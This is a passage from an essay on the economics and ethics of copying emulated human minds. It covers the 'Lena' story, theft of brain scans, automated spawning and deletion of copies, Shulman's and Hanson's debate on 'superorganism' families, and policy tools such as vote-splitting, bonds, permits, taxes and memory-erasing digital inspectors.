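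He is a careful owner for the next eighteen years. Other research organisations receive more than 80 duplicates, each with permission from him or, from 2043, from an organisation he founded to manage the rights. But every recipient can duplicate its file again. The laboratory could have avoided this by keeping the template in New Mexico and letting researchers send their experiments there. Meanwhile, engineers learn to compress the file from about a million terabytes to about seven, so its size no longer stops people from sharing it.

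In 2049 Acevedo learns that many people are sharing his scan and experimenting on it without his permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts decide he has no right to control its use. The scan then becomes the most widely copied brain in the world. He needs a legal right that he can enforce against people who never signed an agreement, and the copies need one too. His refusals have already lost some of their effect, since laboratories can use scans of people who set fewer conditions or were scanned by force.

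Employers then put him to work. Most later uploads panic when they wake up because they know what happens to uploads, but Acevedo's scan predates the industry, so he wakes up cheerful. Operators have found by experiment that he cooperates best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. If a job requires them to reveal the real year, they say that the original Acevedo is enjoying his retirement, because copies who learn that he is dead become withdrawn. This method would fail if an independent visitor told each copy the date, but no law in the story provides for such a visitor.

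He analyses businesses and writes reports well. When operators have him run machines in a kitchen or a warehouse, his work gets worse after 200 to 300 hours of experienced time, and he revolts within another hundred. The operators don't have to give in, because they can restart him from the file. A copy would need a right to stop work that didn't depend on its bargaining power, and some protection against being deleted for using that right.

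This part of the story gives some support to both economists. Acevedo is popular because he cooperates, and scans made for menial work stay docile for thousands of hours, as Caplan would expect. But "red motivation" (presumably pain, though qntm never explains it) works poorly on Acevedo, as Hanson would expect, and his employers get more work out of him by telling him a pleasant lie.

Altogether, the copies live more than 152 billion years, about as many as everyone now on Earth lives in eighteen years combined. Counting illicit, modified copies would raise the total tenfold. Acevedo comes to see the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. That would require a register of all the copies and the power to shut them down, and by then nobody has both.

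### Stealing a mind

Acevedo first lost control of a file that he had allowed others to have, but a file can also be stolen. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". He expected uploads to become somewhat paranoid. Some might prefer a physical body whose skull destroys its contents if anyone breaks in, and might avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

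Bostrom and Shulman say that piracy of digital minds can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Someone who steals Hanne's template and runs it has a captive who remembers her childhood and wants to go home, whereas someone who pirates a spreadsheet program costs its publisher a sale. The crime is much easier to hide than an ordinary kidnapping because Hanne is still at her desk and the company still has its file, so no one has a reason to call the police.

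Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state's wealth might consist largely of the skills of its digital minds, and that a single theft could put it at risk. They also point out that killing a human population destroys what it would have produced, but an attacker who replaces a digital population and leaves the machines running can take over its production.

An owner who could keep the template safe would avoid all this. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson claims that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, and he cites operating-system kernels that have been mathematically proved secure. Caplan disagreed. Such proofs exist, but they cover a particular piece of software under stated assumptions. They don't prevent an employee with a legitimate password from stealing the template to pay off large debts.

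Small risks also add up. Suppose that each place holding the template has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With k places and t years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^(kt)

If each site holding the file had a 1 percent chance of a leak each year, a single vault would have about a 40 percent chance of a leak within fifty years. With 80 laboratories holding the file, roughly as in "Lena", the chance would be 55 percent in the first year and 98 percent within five. The 1 percent is invented, but the calculation shows that two of the purposes in the table conflict. Keeping a backup in several places helps it survive fires and bankruptcies, but each additional place gives thieves another chance to steal it.

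The owner also has limited reason to guard the file. A company will spend on security up to roughly what a theft would cost it, and that amount doesn't include the suffering of stolen copies. If AI systems become cheaper than emulated engineers, Hanne's template may earn nothing, and the company might leave it on an old, unguarded disk, where a thief could still take it and make copies of her suffer.

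Keeping the technology secret might help, since a stolen template is useless without a program to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that making emulation technology open would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness because some arguments suggest that security is achievable. If they are wrong about security, anyone who stole Hanne's template could download the program needed to run it.

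### After one leak

Hanne can't change the brain she had on the day of the scan, so nobody can invalidate a stolen scan the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company changes a stolen password. Recovering the stolen disk would help only if the owner could be sure that nobody had duplicated it first, and there is no way to prove that.

The owner would still have some advantages. Large customers would probably avoid stolen engineers, much as most large firms pay for software they could pirate. The thief would also have to hide the hardware from any inspectors. But hiding it would get easier as chips improve, and a template stolen years earlier would still work.

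So a company might still make money from Hanne after a leak, but it could no longer decide how many copies of her there were. It would also have less reason to limit its own copies, because pirates would be pushing the price down anyway. A court couldn't always tell who was responsible for a copy, either. All the copies start from identical files, so if inspectors found ten thousand miserable Hannes in a rented data centre, the original file wouldn't show whether a thief or the company had started them.

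## Can copying be left to an automatic process?

It's also possible that nobody decided to start ten thousand Hannes. Somebody may have written a short program that starts a copy whenever a job comes in, then left it unattended as the jobs accumulated. "Automatic" copying can mean a program like that, which has an author and an off switch. It can also mean a process with no author or off switch, in which many owners and copies each decide whether to make another copy, but nobody decides on the total. The minds that copy themselves most then become the most common.

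### A new copy for every task

Shulman describes a way of working that is possible only for software. People do their best work for a small part of the week because they get tired, bored and distracted, and they have to sleep. An operator could save Hanne's state at regular intervals, compare the work she did after each save, and find the save that led to her best work, perhaps one from ten on a Tuesday morning, after a good night's sleep and before her first meeting. When a short task arrives, the software starts a copy from that file. It deletes the copy once the task is done, which frees the machine for another copy who is just as rested.

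Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Part of the gain, which Hanson also expects from his spurs, comes from not paying to run a worker who is asleep. Longer jobs need extra saves. Hanne might spend a morning reading the drawings of a bridge. The operator could then save her at noon and start forty copies from there, one for each joint, so that none of them has to read the drawings again. Only the copies' reports survive, so anything they noticed about the bridge but didn't report is lost.

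Suppose that 1,000 tasks arrive every hour and each takes half an hour. The number of copies running at any moment is the number of arrivals per hour times the hours each copy lasts:

1,000 × 0.5 = 500

The software starts and deletes 24,000 copies a day, or nearly 8.8 million a year, but an inspector would find only 500 running at any time. If the operator splits the same work into fifteen-minute pieces, the number running and the electricity bill stay the same, but 48,000 copies start and end each day. A legal limit on the number running at once wouldn't affect either daily total.

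*Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that it will often be convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, which is "in a sense killing a person". How much that matters depends partly on what a very short life is worth, and partly on how the copy feels about being turned off. Each copy of Hanne wakes up on what feels like Tuesday morning and learns that it will be turned off in half an hour. If this upsets her, she may spend the time dwelling on it instead of checking a joint. Shulman expects that copies who care mainly about themselves would rather escape, so the scheme suits people who accept deletion. An operator would find out within a few runs whether Hanne accepts it.

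Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, also mentions editing the effects of tiredness and boredom out of a brain state. An operator who could do that might keep the same 500 copies working for years without deleting anyone. But the operator would have to know which changes in a brain constitute tiredness, whereas restarting Hanne requires only a file and a clock. Restarting, which uses up 24,000 copies a day, would therefore probably be available first.

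### Tasks that make more tasks

A rule of one copy per task gives a predictable number only if the tasks come from outside. Copies also make work for each other. A Hanne who finds a doubtful weld may ask for a second opinion and a new load calculation, and each request starts another copy. If every task leads on average to r further tasks, then one request from a customer produces

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

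tasks altogether, provided r is below 1. At r = 0.5 that is two copies per request, and at 0.9 it is ten. At 1.1 the sum has no limit. The first half-hour's 500 copies would have about 48,500 successors running a day later, busily checking one another's work, even if no customer had sent anything since.

Companies that rent servers already use rules that start more machines when traffic rises, and they usually set a maximum. If a similar rule controlled the copying of a mind, a maximum of 2,000 copies would make any further work wait in a queue. Without a maximum, runaway copying would continue until the money or the hardware ran out.

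The copies might also run on somebody else's hardware. Sotala estimated that a digital mind no better at hacking than the best criminals of the time could run 12,000 copies of itself on other people's computers. He assumed computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. The estimate is far too high for an emulation, because he also assumed a mind that needs only 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of what Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a simplified mouse brain. The lowest figure he quotes for an upload is 10¹⁸, and at that rate all the hacked computers together couldn't run one copy of Hanne.

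### Who answers for the rule

At the company with 1,000 tasks an hour, nobody decided to make 24,000 copies a day. One person wrote the rule that each task starts one copy, and the customers decided how many tasks to send. Some customers may not know that pressing "check" starts a copy of an engineer that runs for half an hour. If the copies turned out to be suffering, everyone involved could deny responsibility, the customers because they had only sent drawings and the person who wrote the rule because he had never started a copy himself.

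Whoever writes the copying rule has less excuse than the customer who triggers it. The writer chooses the saved state, the length of the task, the deletion at the end and any maximum number of copies. Those choices determine nearly everything that happens to a copy, while a customer determines only whether another one is made. The company that pays for the machines can't easily plead ignorance either, because its monthly bill shows how much its rule has been running. It can also end the copying by not paying.

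Someone with the authority to stop the rule has to be available at any hour. Stopping is unusually easy when the tasks are short. Once someone switches off the rule, no new copies start, and half an hour later every task is finished and the machines are empty. If the rule had started copies who expected to live for years, switching it off would leave all of them running, and somebody would still have to pay for the electricity.

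Deletion also destroys evidence. A copy that objects is deleted within hours, and its objection is lost unless the software records it. If one copy in a thousand refuses the task, an operator making 24,000 copies a day might dismiss the 24 refusals as noise. But those 24 copies started from exactly the same state as the others, so many of the others may share the objection and do the task anyway. The operator could easily add a line of code that halts all copying after the tenth refusal and calls a person, but an operator with orders to fill has little reason to add it unless somebody else insists.

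### A custodian that keeps the number steady

A rule can also hold the number of people constant, whatever the demand. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (Clarke, 1956), the Central Computer of Diaspar, the last city on a desert Earth, stores the pattern of every citizen. It builds a body when a citizen's turn comes and returns the pattern to storage after a life of about a thousand years. Ten million people, a hundredth of the citizens, live in the city at a time, while the rest wait in the memory banks. According to the review site Mal Warwick on Books, their eventual return keeps the population steady.

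Clarke's figures are consistent. If ten million people are alive at a time and each lives a thousand years, about 10,000 leave every year, so the computer must bring back about 27 a day. With a billion citizens taking turns, each waits 99,000 years on average between lives, and Jeserac, the tutor of the hero Alvin, expects to sleep for perhaps a hundred thousand. The waiting times differ from person to person under fixed laws, so the same ten million people never live together twice.

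This custodian is much gentler than Hanne's operator. It doesn't bring people to life to do a task, and citizens can erase unwanted memories before they are stored. They can expect to come back. But it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the rule, which is over a billion years old. Jeserac can describe it, but he can't say exactly how the founders made it work or explain its exceptions. One exception is Alvin, who has never lived before. Gaydosik (2019) counts him as one of only fifteen new people in the city's history in *The City and the Stars*, a reference article on the novel. Jeserac admits that the founders may have planned Alvin from the beginning, or that he may be a chance combination, so Jeserac wouldn't know if the machine had made a mistake.

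The citizens also don't seem to want a different number. According to Clarke's prologue, the founders designed the people and the city together, to suit each other. That makes the limit easy to keep, for much the same reason that an operator can easily get consent from a copy it has edited. The citizens' acceptance therefore doesn't show whether ten million is a good number, and the 990 million people in storage can't ask for a higher one.

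### When nobody sets the rule

The Central Computer can keep the number of people in Diaspar steady because nobody else there makes people. If many owners have templates, and many copies are free to copy themselves, both the total and the mix of people depend on all of them. Hanson treated this in 1994 as very fast Darwinian evolution.

He thinks evolution should eventually favour biological people who want large families, such as the Hutterites, a North American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. But this takes many generations, and children often disagree with their parents about how to live. Copying removes both obstacles, because a copy can start work at once and begins with all of its parent's values.

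Hanson expects that as wages fall towards the cost of running an upload, the dominant values will become those of the few original uploads who will work for the least. After that, values can change further only as people change with age or under extreme circumstances. A lot therefore depends on who gets scanned early, because selection can't multiply people like Pål if none of them are in that group.

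Hanson expects lenders to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. The copies may also add some variety. Hanson says that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he suggests that someone in a family of a million copies would try even harder to be different. So the process involves many deliberate choices, and it is automatic only in that nobody chooses their overall result.

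Small differences are enough. Suppose that Hanne and Pål each have 1,000 copies. In every round of copying Pål's family grows by 12 percent and Hanne's by 10 percent, perhaps because her copies spend some of their income on evenings off. After n rounds, the ratio of his family to hers is

(1.12 / 1.10)ⁿ

| Rounds | Påls per Hanne | Påls as a share of both families |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 54% |
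| 100 | 6.1 | 86% |
| 200 | 37 | 97% |
| 500 | about 8,200 | 99.99% |

If each round lasted a human generation of 25 years, the first hundred would take 2,500 years. But the economy in *The Age of Em* doubles about every month. A family that grows by 12 percent a round doubles in about six rounds, so if it kept pace with an economy like that, each round would last about five days and the first hundred would take about sixteen months.

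Hanne's family has grown from 1,000 to nearly 14 million in that time, and a Hanne who hadn't seen the statistics might think it was doing well. The family starts to lose members when the amount of hardware stops growing. If there were only ever 10 million machines, divided equally at the start, the same advantage would leave about 1,200 Hannes after 500 rounds.

The example makes the strong assumption that the gap in growth lasts. If the Hannes figured out after twenty rounds what the Påls were doing and matched it, the ratio would stay at 1.4 to 1. But they might have to give up their evenings to do so, and then selection would have changed the Hannes instead of replacing them.

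### What selection rewards

Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage of uploads the highest long-term return on its investments, which include copies, training and leisure. He thinks uploads who make copies just because they like having lots of them will become more numerous for a while, but will eventually fall behind in both wealth and numbers because they spend money on copies that don't earn back their cost. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves will fall behind as well.

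Selection among families of copies would change how people feel about dying. Suppose that a venture needs ten copies at $1,000 each. Nine will probably run out of money, and their landlords will evict them from their hardware, but the tenth should earn $15,000. A family that regards the nine evictions as no worse than forgetting a drunken party will accept the venture and turn $10,000 into $15,000, so it will grow faster than a family that refuses because it regards them as nine deaths.

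The winning family would be careless with copies but still cautious about its own survival. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolution favours values that are roughly logarithmic in short-run returns, so that going from $1 million to $2 million counts for as much as going from $2 million to $4 million, and no possible gain makes up for a real risk of losing everything. A family that staked all its money on each venture would sooner or later lose it, so selection would produce families that are careful with money.

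### What might get lost

Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes two ways this could end in the loss of things people value. He sees no reason to think that evolution will preserve them just because it once produced them.

In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because the modules do it better. Sotala cites the extreme case, a population that gets all its skills from a very small number of modules and learns hardly anything for itself. If consciousness depends on the kind of mind the uploads started with, there may eventually be nobody left who feels anything or benefits from the economy, even though the economy could continue and grow more sophisticated.

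In the other scenario the uploads stay conscious but stop having fun. Bostrom suggests that people joke, dance and make music partly because doing so once advertised good qualities to mates and allies. An employer who can test a mind directly doesn't need the advertisement, so a sense of humour becomes an expense. This account of why people joke is disputed, but even if it is wrong, any pleasure that costs an employer more than it earns is at risk.

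It isn't clear how many pleasures fall into that group. Bostrom returned to the question in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that appears in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). He writes that joyful workers might be more prone to flights of fancy that employers don't want, and that a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be the most productive attitude in most jobs. He claims only that nobody knows this to be false. *Superintelligence 18* lists some opposing points, including that employers would probably select people who like work, and that emulations would be free of injuries and some other present causes of unhappiness.

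Hanson is less worried, because he expects selection to remove only "frills" that don't contribute enough to long-term productivity, and he doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. On that view, Hanne's evenings off would survive if they improved her work enough to close the two-point gap with Pål. He also thinks the wish to have children would be among the hardest values to change, though a child would usually be a poor investment compared with another trained adult.

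### Families that don't mind deletion

Shulman connects the two kinds of automatic copying. He argues that competition would favour families that copy and delete members by rule, and whose members accept deletion to serve the family's aims. He calls such a family a superorganism, a word biologists also use for ant colonies.

Shulman's argument begins with the advantages of being able to delete copies freely. Besides starting every task from a peak state, a family could experiment on its own training. It could teach bridge law to ten thousand copies, each in a different way, test them, use the best one as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or surgery, though Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. A family that couldn't delete failed copies would have to keep paying to run them.

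Shulman's argument also requires people who would agree to be deleted. Some would agree because they think they survive in their other copies. Others might think that deletion is death and accept it anyway. Shulman imagines a soldier who would die for her country, and might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies took up her plans and commitments. Training could also make copies more willing. If Hanne makes two copies and cares equally about both, she has a reason to train them to care equally about each other, even if she started out caring only about her own future.

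The family also has to stay loyal. It could test its members in staged situations before trusting them, and observe their software directly. Copies might still change their minds as they live separate lives, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before that could happen. Sotala points out that copies with no interests apart from the group's wouldn't need supervisors or penalties to make them do their share. In a large group of self-interested people, everyone is tempted to leave the common work to others, because one person's effort makes so little difference.

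In the argument, competition then favors superorganisms. Suppose wages have fallen to the running cost, so a copy of Hanne earns $1,000 a year and spends it all on her machine. A superorganism whose members do 20 percent more work on the same machine can offer up to $1,200 for it. Hanne can't match that, so she stops running. In the earlier example her family lost only its share of a growing population, but here a modest advantage is enough to remove anyone who depends on wages. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market.

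A country could ban superorganisms, but it would have to compete with countries that didn't. Shulman gives the example of two powers with weapons that would let either destroy the other in a first strike, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's people. For ordinary individuals, a 90 percent chance of death is a terrible risk to take for victory. A superorganism would regard these deaths as routine deletion, and it could build new hardware with what it captured. If its population doubled every month, it would make up the loss in a little over three months.

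### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are the best way to achieve it. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. For example, ten Hannes who all want to finish an inspection may start with the same joint.

He also thinks shared values are expensive. Shulman's argument seems to him to assume that a mind keeps its values in something like a small file, which costs no more to duplicate than to vary. But values may not separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. As the parts of a large organisation adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart too, and somebody has to find and correct the differences. Hanson sees the same pattern in nature and in human organisations. There is a lot of value sharing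 within one brain or one team, and much less across a species or a nation. (Even the cells of a single body, which share nearly all their genes, sometimes turn into cancers.)

Limiting every copy to a brief life would keep its values fixed, but the family would innovate less. Copies who work at different jobs for years become good at different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The best single template for all jobs could be much worse at each of them than a specialist. Hanson also doesn't expect selection and testing to increase loyalty without drawbacks. Evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he suspects that making them even more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

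Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and they managed without forming a superorganism. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can't pay to continue. Hanson concedes that this would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, though less strongly than a superorganism would select for devotion. Copies need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other families, so applying those rights within a family would take little extra effort.

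He therefore predicts only that workers who do a similar range of tasks might well be copies of one highly trained person, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result. He sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

### Where they still disagree

Shulman's scheme is a partial answer to the point about innovation. A family could save both its bridge specialist and its tunnel specialist instead of merging them, then start copies from whichever suits the task. But the specialists would still have learned their trades separately, perhaps over years, and could have come to want different things. Whether a family can detect this with little effort is probably the main question between the two views, and nobody can answer it without an emulation to test.

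Hanson's contracts also have a weakness, because the parent agrees to the terms and the copy may refuse them, as Hanne's copy did at the railway. Somebody then has to evict a person who is pleading to stay. In a superorganism no copy refuses, so nothing has to be enforced, but there is also no refusal to warn that something may be wrong. Shared values aren't enough to make a superorganism, as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out. Copies who all put themselves first have the same values, but they would be useless as a superorganism.

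The two accounts also differ on the number of copies. Contracts leave the number to the market. Shulman thinks a superorganism could make fewer copies, because its members would forgo those that reduced the family's profit. On the engineers' wage curve, the market would produce 10 million copies and a restrained superorganism 2.5 million. Competition between superorganisms would erode this restraint, as competition between families does. Both figures count only the copies running at one time. If each task took half an hour, even 2.5 million running copies would mean 120 million copies started and deleted each day.

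Whether a national ban could last also depends on which of them is right. If contracts capture most of the gains, as Hanson believes, a country that forbids superorganisms gives up very little and can probably keep its ban. If superorganisms add even two percentage points of growth a round, the country's economy could shrink from the same size as that of a neighbour that allows them to a sixth of it in sixteen months. Shulman expects such a country to drop the ban or fall under the influence of countries without one. The only exception he allows is a singleton, a single decision-making order above all countries that can control this kind of competition.

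## Can a government or another institution set the number?

Most proposals for limiting copies begin with things that national governments already do, such as counting votes and paying benefits, and with what would go wrong if citizens could copy themselves. Few begin with a single world authority.

### Votes and income support

Suppose a town has 100 citizens, and one of them, Hanne, makes 150 copies of herself. If the copies can vote, she and they have 151 of the 250 votes and win every election in which they all agree. This could happen even if she didn't want power and made the copies to design bridges. If they all still disliked the same local tax, they could vote it down even if the other 99 citizens wanted to keep it.

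*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that people who make copies might have to share their own voting power with them. Like one vote per branch within a family, this would stop anyone from gaining votes by copying, but each Hanne would have only 1/151 of a vote. If a thief started a thousand stolen Hannes, the real one's vote would also shrink to almost nothing, unless the rule covered only copies she had agreed to. For illegal mass copying, the paper suggests limiting the copies' political power to remove the incentive to make them, but those copies would then have less say than other people because of someone else's crime.

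While debating with Hanson how to count a family of copies, the bioethicist James Hughes wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. In the town, the family would have 151 of the 250 votes for the chamber of bodies but only one of 100 for the chamber of personalities. It couldn't pass a law on its own, but it could block every law the others wanted. Hughes offered the idea as a guess and said he found the whole prospect very troubling.

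Benefits have a similar problem. A fund of $1 million a year can pay 100 people $10,000 each. If copies have the same claim and the number of claimants grows to 10,000, each gets $100. That is a tenth of what a copy costs to run in the engineers example, and no use to a biological person. Paying according to need wouldn't help the biological people either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fund spent where it does the most good might buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

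Ordinary population growth could exhaust a fund too, but a population growing at one percent a year takes more than 460 years to increase a hundredfold. A family that doubled every month would grow that much in seven months. So Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run. They also want such rules to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, whether because of how people would treat them or how they were made.

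*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also discusses single minds that might benefit from resources far more than any human could. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper conflates this issue with the combined claims of a great many minds. Copies of Hanne raise only the problem of numbers, since each has the same claim on the fund as Hanne, and a limit on copying would deal with that problem.

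### Would the limits be fair?

Hanne might object that most countries don't limit how many children a biological person can have. Shulman and Bostrom answer by imagining that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Some would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and societies would probably restrict the practice before it bankrupted them. If that restriction would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds who can copy themselves as quickly.

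The test rests on the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. It allows different rules for people who can reproduce in a second, but it wouldn't allow a town to refuse benefits to a copy just because she runs on chips. It also leaves open how strict the limit should be, since people with reactors in their gardens might accept a rule against having a thousand babies but oppose a rule against having three.

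*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Bostrom and Shulman's propositions too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they had tried to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds it was never meant for. Ideas such as consent and exploitation come from humans and other animals, which evolved to resent coercion. A designed mind might resent different things. The essay gives the example of a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters on social media. After the election the systems keep posting, because arguing is all they were selected for. Silencing one of them might be as bad for it as suffocation is for a human, so asking whether it has a right to free speech does little to settle what to do.

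The same could apply to copying. A mind trained to want copies of itself might suffer far more from being refused a permit than a disappointed parent does. If governments gave the most permits to whoever suffered most without them, people could get more permits by building minds like that. Limiting the number of copies would then also require limiting which desires people may build into a mind. Bostrom and Shulman's list includes a similar recommendation, that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population.

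One of the two authors replied in the comments that they had published the list as a working outline, and that it was "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". He guessed that analogies with human society work poorly here, but said that reasoning from first principles might be at least as prone to error, and that he had some patience for both.

I think the critic is right about minds that people design or heavily edit. A faithful copy of Hanne is different, because she resents coercion as much as Hanne did when she was scanned. The human rights that fit her badly are mainly those that depend on nobody being able to change the number of people quickly, such as an equal vote or an equal share of a fund.

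### Bonds and permits

Shulman and Bostrom mention two ways to limit reproduction directly. Under the first, anyone who wants to create a child would have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. In the engineers example that is about $33,000, the same endowment that lets a copy live on the interest. The bond pays to keep the copy running only if she can't find work or refuses it, as Hanne's copy refused the railway.

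A bond costs a rich person very little, since the money goes on earning interest. Someone who has to borrow the $33,000 at six percent and earns three percent on it loses about $1,000 a year, which doubles the cost of having a copy. So a bond would limit poor people's copying much more than rich people's. The bond could also be too small. If AI systems bid up the price of chips and the running cost doubled, the money would run out after about 23 years.

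The other instrument is a quota of tradable permits. Suppose a government issues permits for 2.5 million engineers, so that each copy earns $2,000 a year. Hanne's copies insist on keeping $1,600, so they can offer up to $400 a year for a permit. Pål's copies need only $1,100 and can offer up to $900, so they would end up with nearly all the permits. A tradable quota would limit the number of copies but still select the most compliant ones, as the free market does.

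The government could prevent this by giving every citizen the same number of permits and banning sales. But people who didn't want a copy would then hold permits worth hundreds of dollars a year, and many would probably rent them out secretly.

Whoever issues permits also has to decide what to count. A permit for each running copy wouldn't limit how many short-lived copies an operator starts and deletes. A permit for each start would, but it would cost the same for a copy who runs for half an hour as for one who runs for fifty years. A government worried about votes or benefits needs to count people who are around for years, while one worried about deletion needs to count starts.

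### Taxes and a minimum income

A tax or a minimum income limits copying by raising the wage a copy must earn. Under the invented wage curve for engineers, free copying leads to 10 million copies, each earning $1,000 a year. If the government charges $1,000 a year for every running copy, a copy has to earn $2,000 to be worth making, and copying stops at 2.5 million. If the law instead forbids running a copy with an income below $4,000, copying stops at 625,000.

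| Rule | Yearly cost to the employer | Copies | Who gets the money above running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 10 million | Nobody, there is none |
| $1,000 tax per copy | $2,000 | 2.5 million | The government |
| $4,000 minimum income | $4,000 | 625,000 | The copies |

In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose from the change, such as workers whose wages had fallen. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. In the table, an engineer has $1,000 left after paying the tax, the same as without it. If the government gave the money back to each copy, the refund would cancel the tax and the number of copies would return to 10 million. His warning about revolt also covered especially heavy taxes on uploads.

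The tax revenue gives the government its own interest in the number of copies. On this curve, a tax of $1,000 raises the most money, $2.5 billion a year. A government that wanted as much money as possible would therefore choose the same number of copies as a family with no competitors, and for the same reason.

Under a tax, the number of copies also rises when hardware gets cheaper. If the running cost fell to $500, the same $1,000 tax would allow 4.4 million copies, while a quota would keep the number at 2.5 million.

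A minimum income leaves copies with money, but its effect on their number depends on who pays. If employers pay, they hire fewer copies. If the state tops up every copy's earnings to $4,000, copies become worth making even for work that earns almost nothing, and the number rises until the state runs out of money. So the guarantee has to be a condition of running a copy rather than a benefit that copies can claim afterwards.

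In the debate between Hanson and Hughes, Hughes wanted laws of this kind and suggested requiring every upload to spend at least 30 percent of its computing time on itself instead of on paid work. If the time off didn't make the copies work better, a year of full-time work would cost employers $1,429 instead of $1,000, and about 7 million copies would be running. They would be as poor as before but have 30 percent of their time to themselves.

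Hughes accepted Hanson's point that raising wages a lot would prevent most uploads from existing, and didn't mind. He compared rules that raise wages to the laws that made parents send children to school instead of to the fields, which reduced the economic incentive to have children. He also held that only existing people have rights, so preventing an upload from existing wrongs nobody. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, and that the missing lives should count against the policy, though not necessarily decide the matter.

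They also disagreed about whom redistribution should help. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor, but Hanson kept asking who the poor were. A highly copied family might be very rich in total while each member had almost nothing, and a biological person with fifty times a copy's income could still be closer to starving. Hughes conceded that he didn't know whether to treat such a family as one rich person or many poor ones. A government that wanted to set a minimum income would have to decide this first.

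### Hidden copies

The more a rule raises the cost of a legal copy, the more an employer saves by hiding one. In the engineers example, a hidden copy saves $1,000 a year under the tax and $3,000 under the minimum income.

Hanson gave Hughes a starker example, in which running an upload costs $1 a year but the law sets the wage at $100. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees, who would cost him $1 million a year if he hired them legally. He could instead make 10,000 copies of himself and run them for $10,000 a year, plus whatever it costs to hide the computers. The copies presumably wouldn't complain, since they are John and it is his business.

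Hanson thought that, to catch John, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload at all efficiently. The alternative was to estimate how many people a business needs to make what it sells. For example, an official might visit a firm that designs forty bridges a month with only three registered engineers. This would work less well if the firm could plausibly say that AI systems did most of the designing.

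Hanson found it hard to imagine a government raising upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. In the engineers example, a tenfold increase would mean wages of $10,000 a year and 100,000 copies, so even under his pessimistic limit a government could prevent 99% of the copies. But the factor of ten is a guess, and the real limit would depend on how much hardware an employer would need to hide.

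Hughes replied that people also evade taxes and minimum wages today, and governments respond by improving enforcement. As an example, he said that he broke the speed limit every day on the way to work and had been fined twice in ten years, because catching everybody would take far more police than Connecticut could afford. A tracker in every car would make enforcement cheap. The public would then have to decide whether it really wanted the limit, and he suspected people would raise it to the speed they already drive.

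The same thing might happen with copies. A strict limit that few people obey lets voters feel they have dealt with the problem, but a limit that the state can enforce on everyone, including the voters, has to be one they can accept. Hughes, with the American response to terrorism in mind, granted that democracies can spend huge sums unwisely on enforcement and destroy liberties in the process.

Once inspectors find John's business, somebody has to decide whom to punish. Threatening his copies with deletion won't deter them if they don't mind being deleted. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at such a group's goals or at its creator. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson considered holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does, and using fines where possible so that families could insure against each other's crimes. An insurer would then have its own reason to check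 for hidden copies, and could charge John's family more if they refused the check.

### Inspectors that forget

Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a mind, including privately owned computers. They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home, since an owner could create, imprison and kill a mind inside a machine without anyone outside noticing.

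They also propose a way to search a computer without exposing everything on it. The inspector would itself be a digital mind. The authorities would load it onto a company's machines with full access, so that it could count the copies, compare them with a register and see how the company treats them. It would report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so the company could check beforehand that the inspector couldn't pass on trade secrets.

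This would protect legitimate secrets much better than a human inspector would, but it has weaknesses. The automated inspector can search only the machines that somebody shows it, so the authorities would still have to find hidden ones by other means, perhaps by their electricity use. Publishing the code doesn't prove that the machine is running that code. Bostrom and Shulman also accept that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

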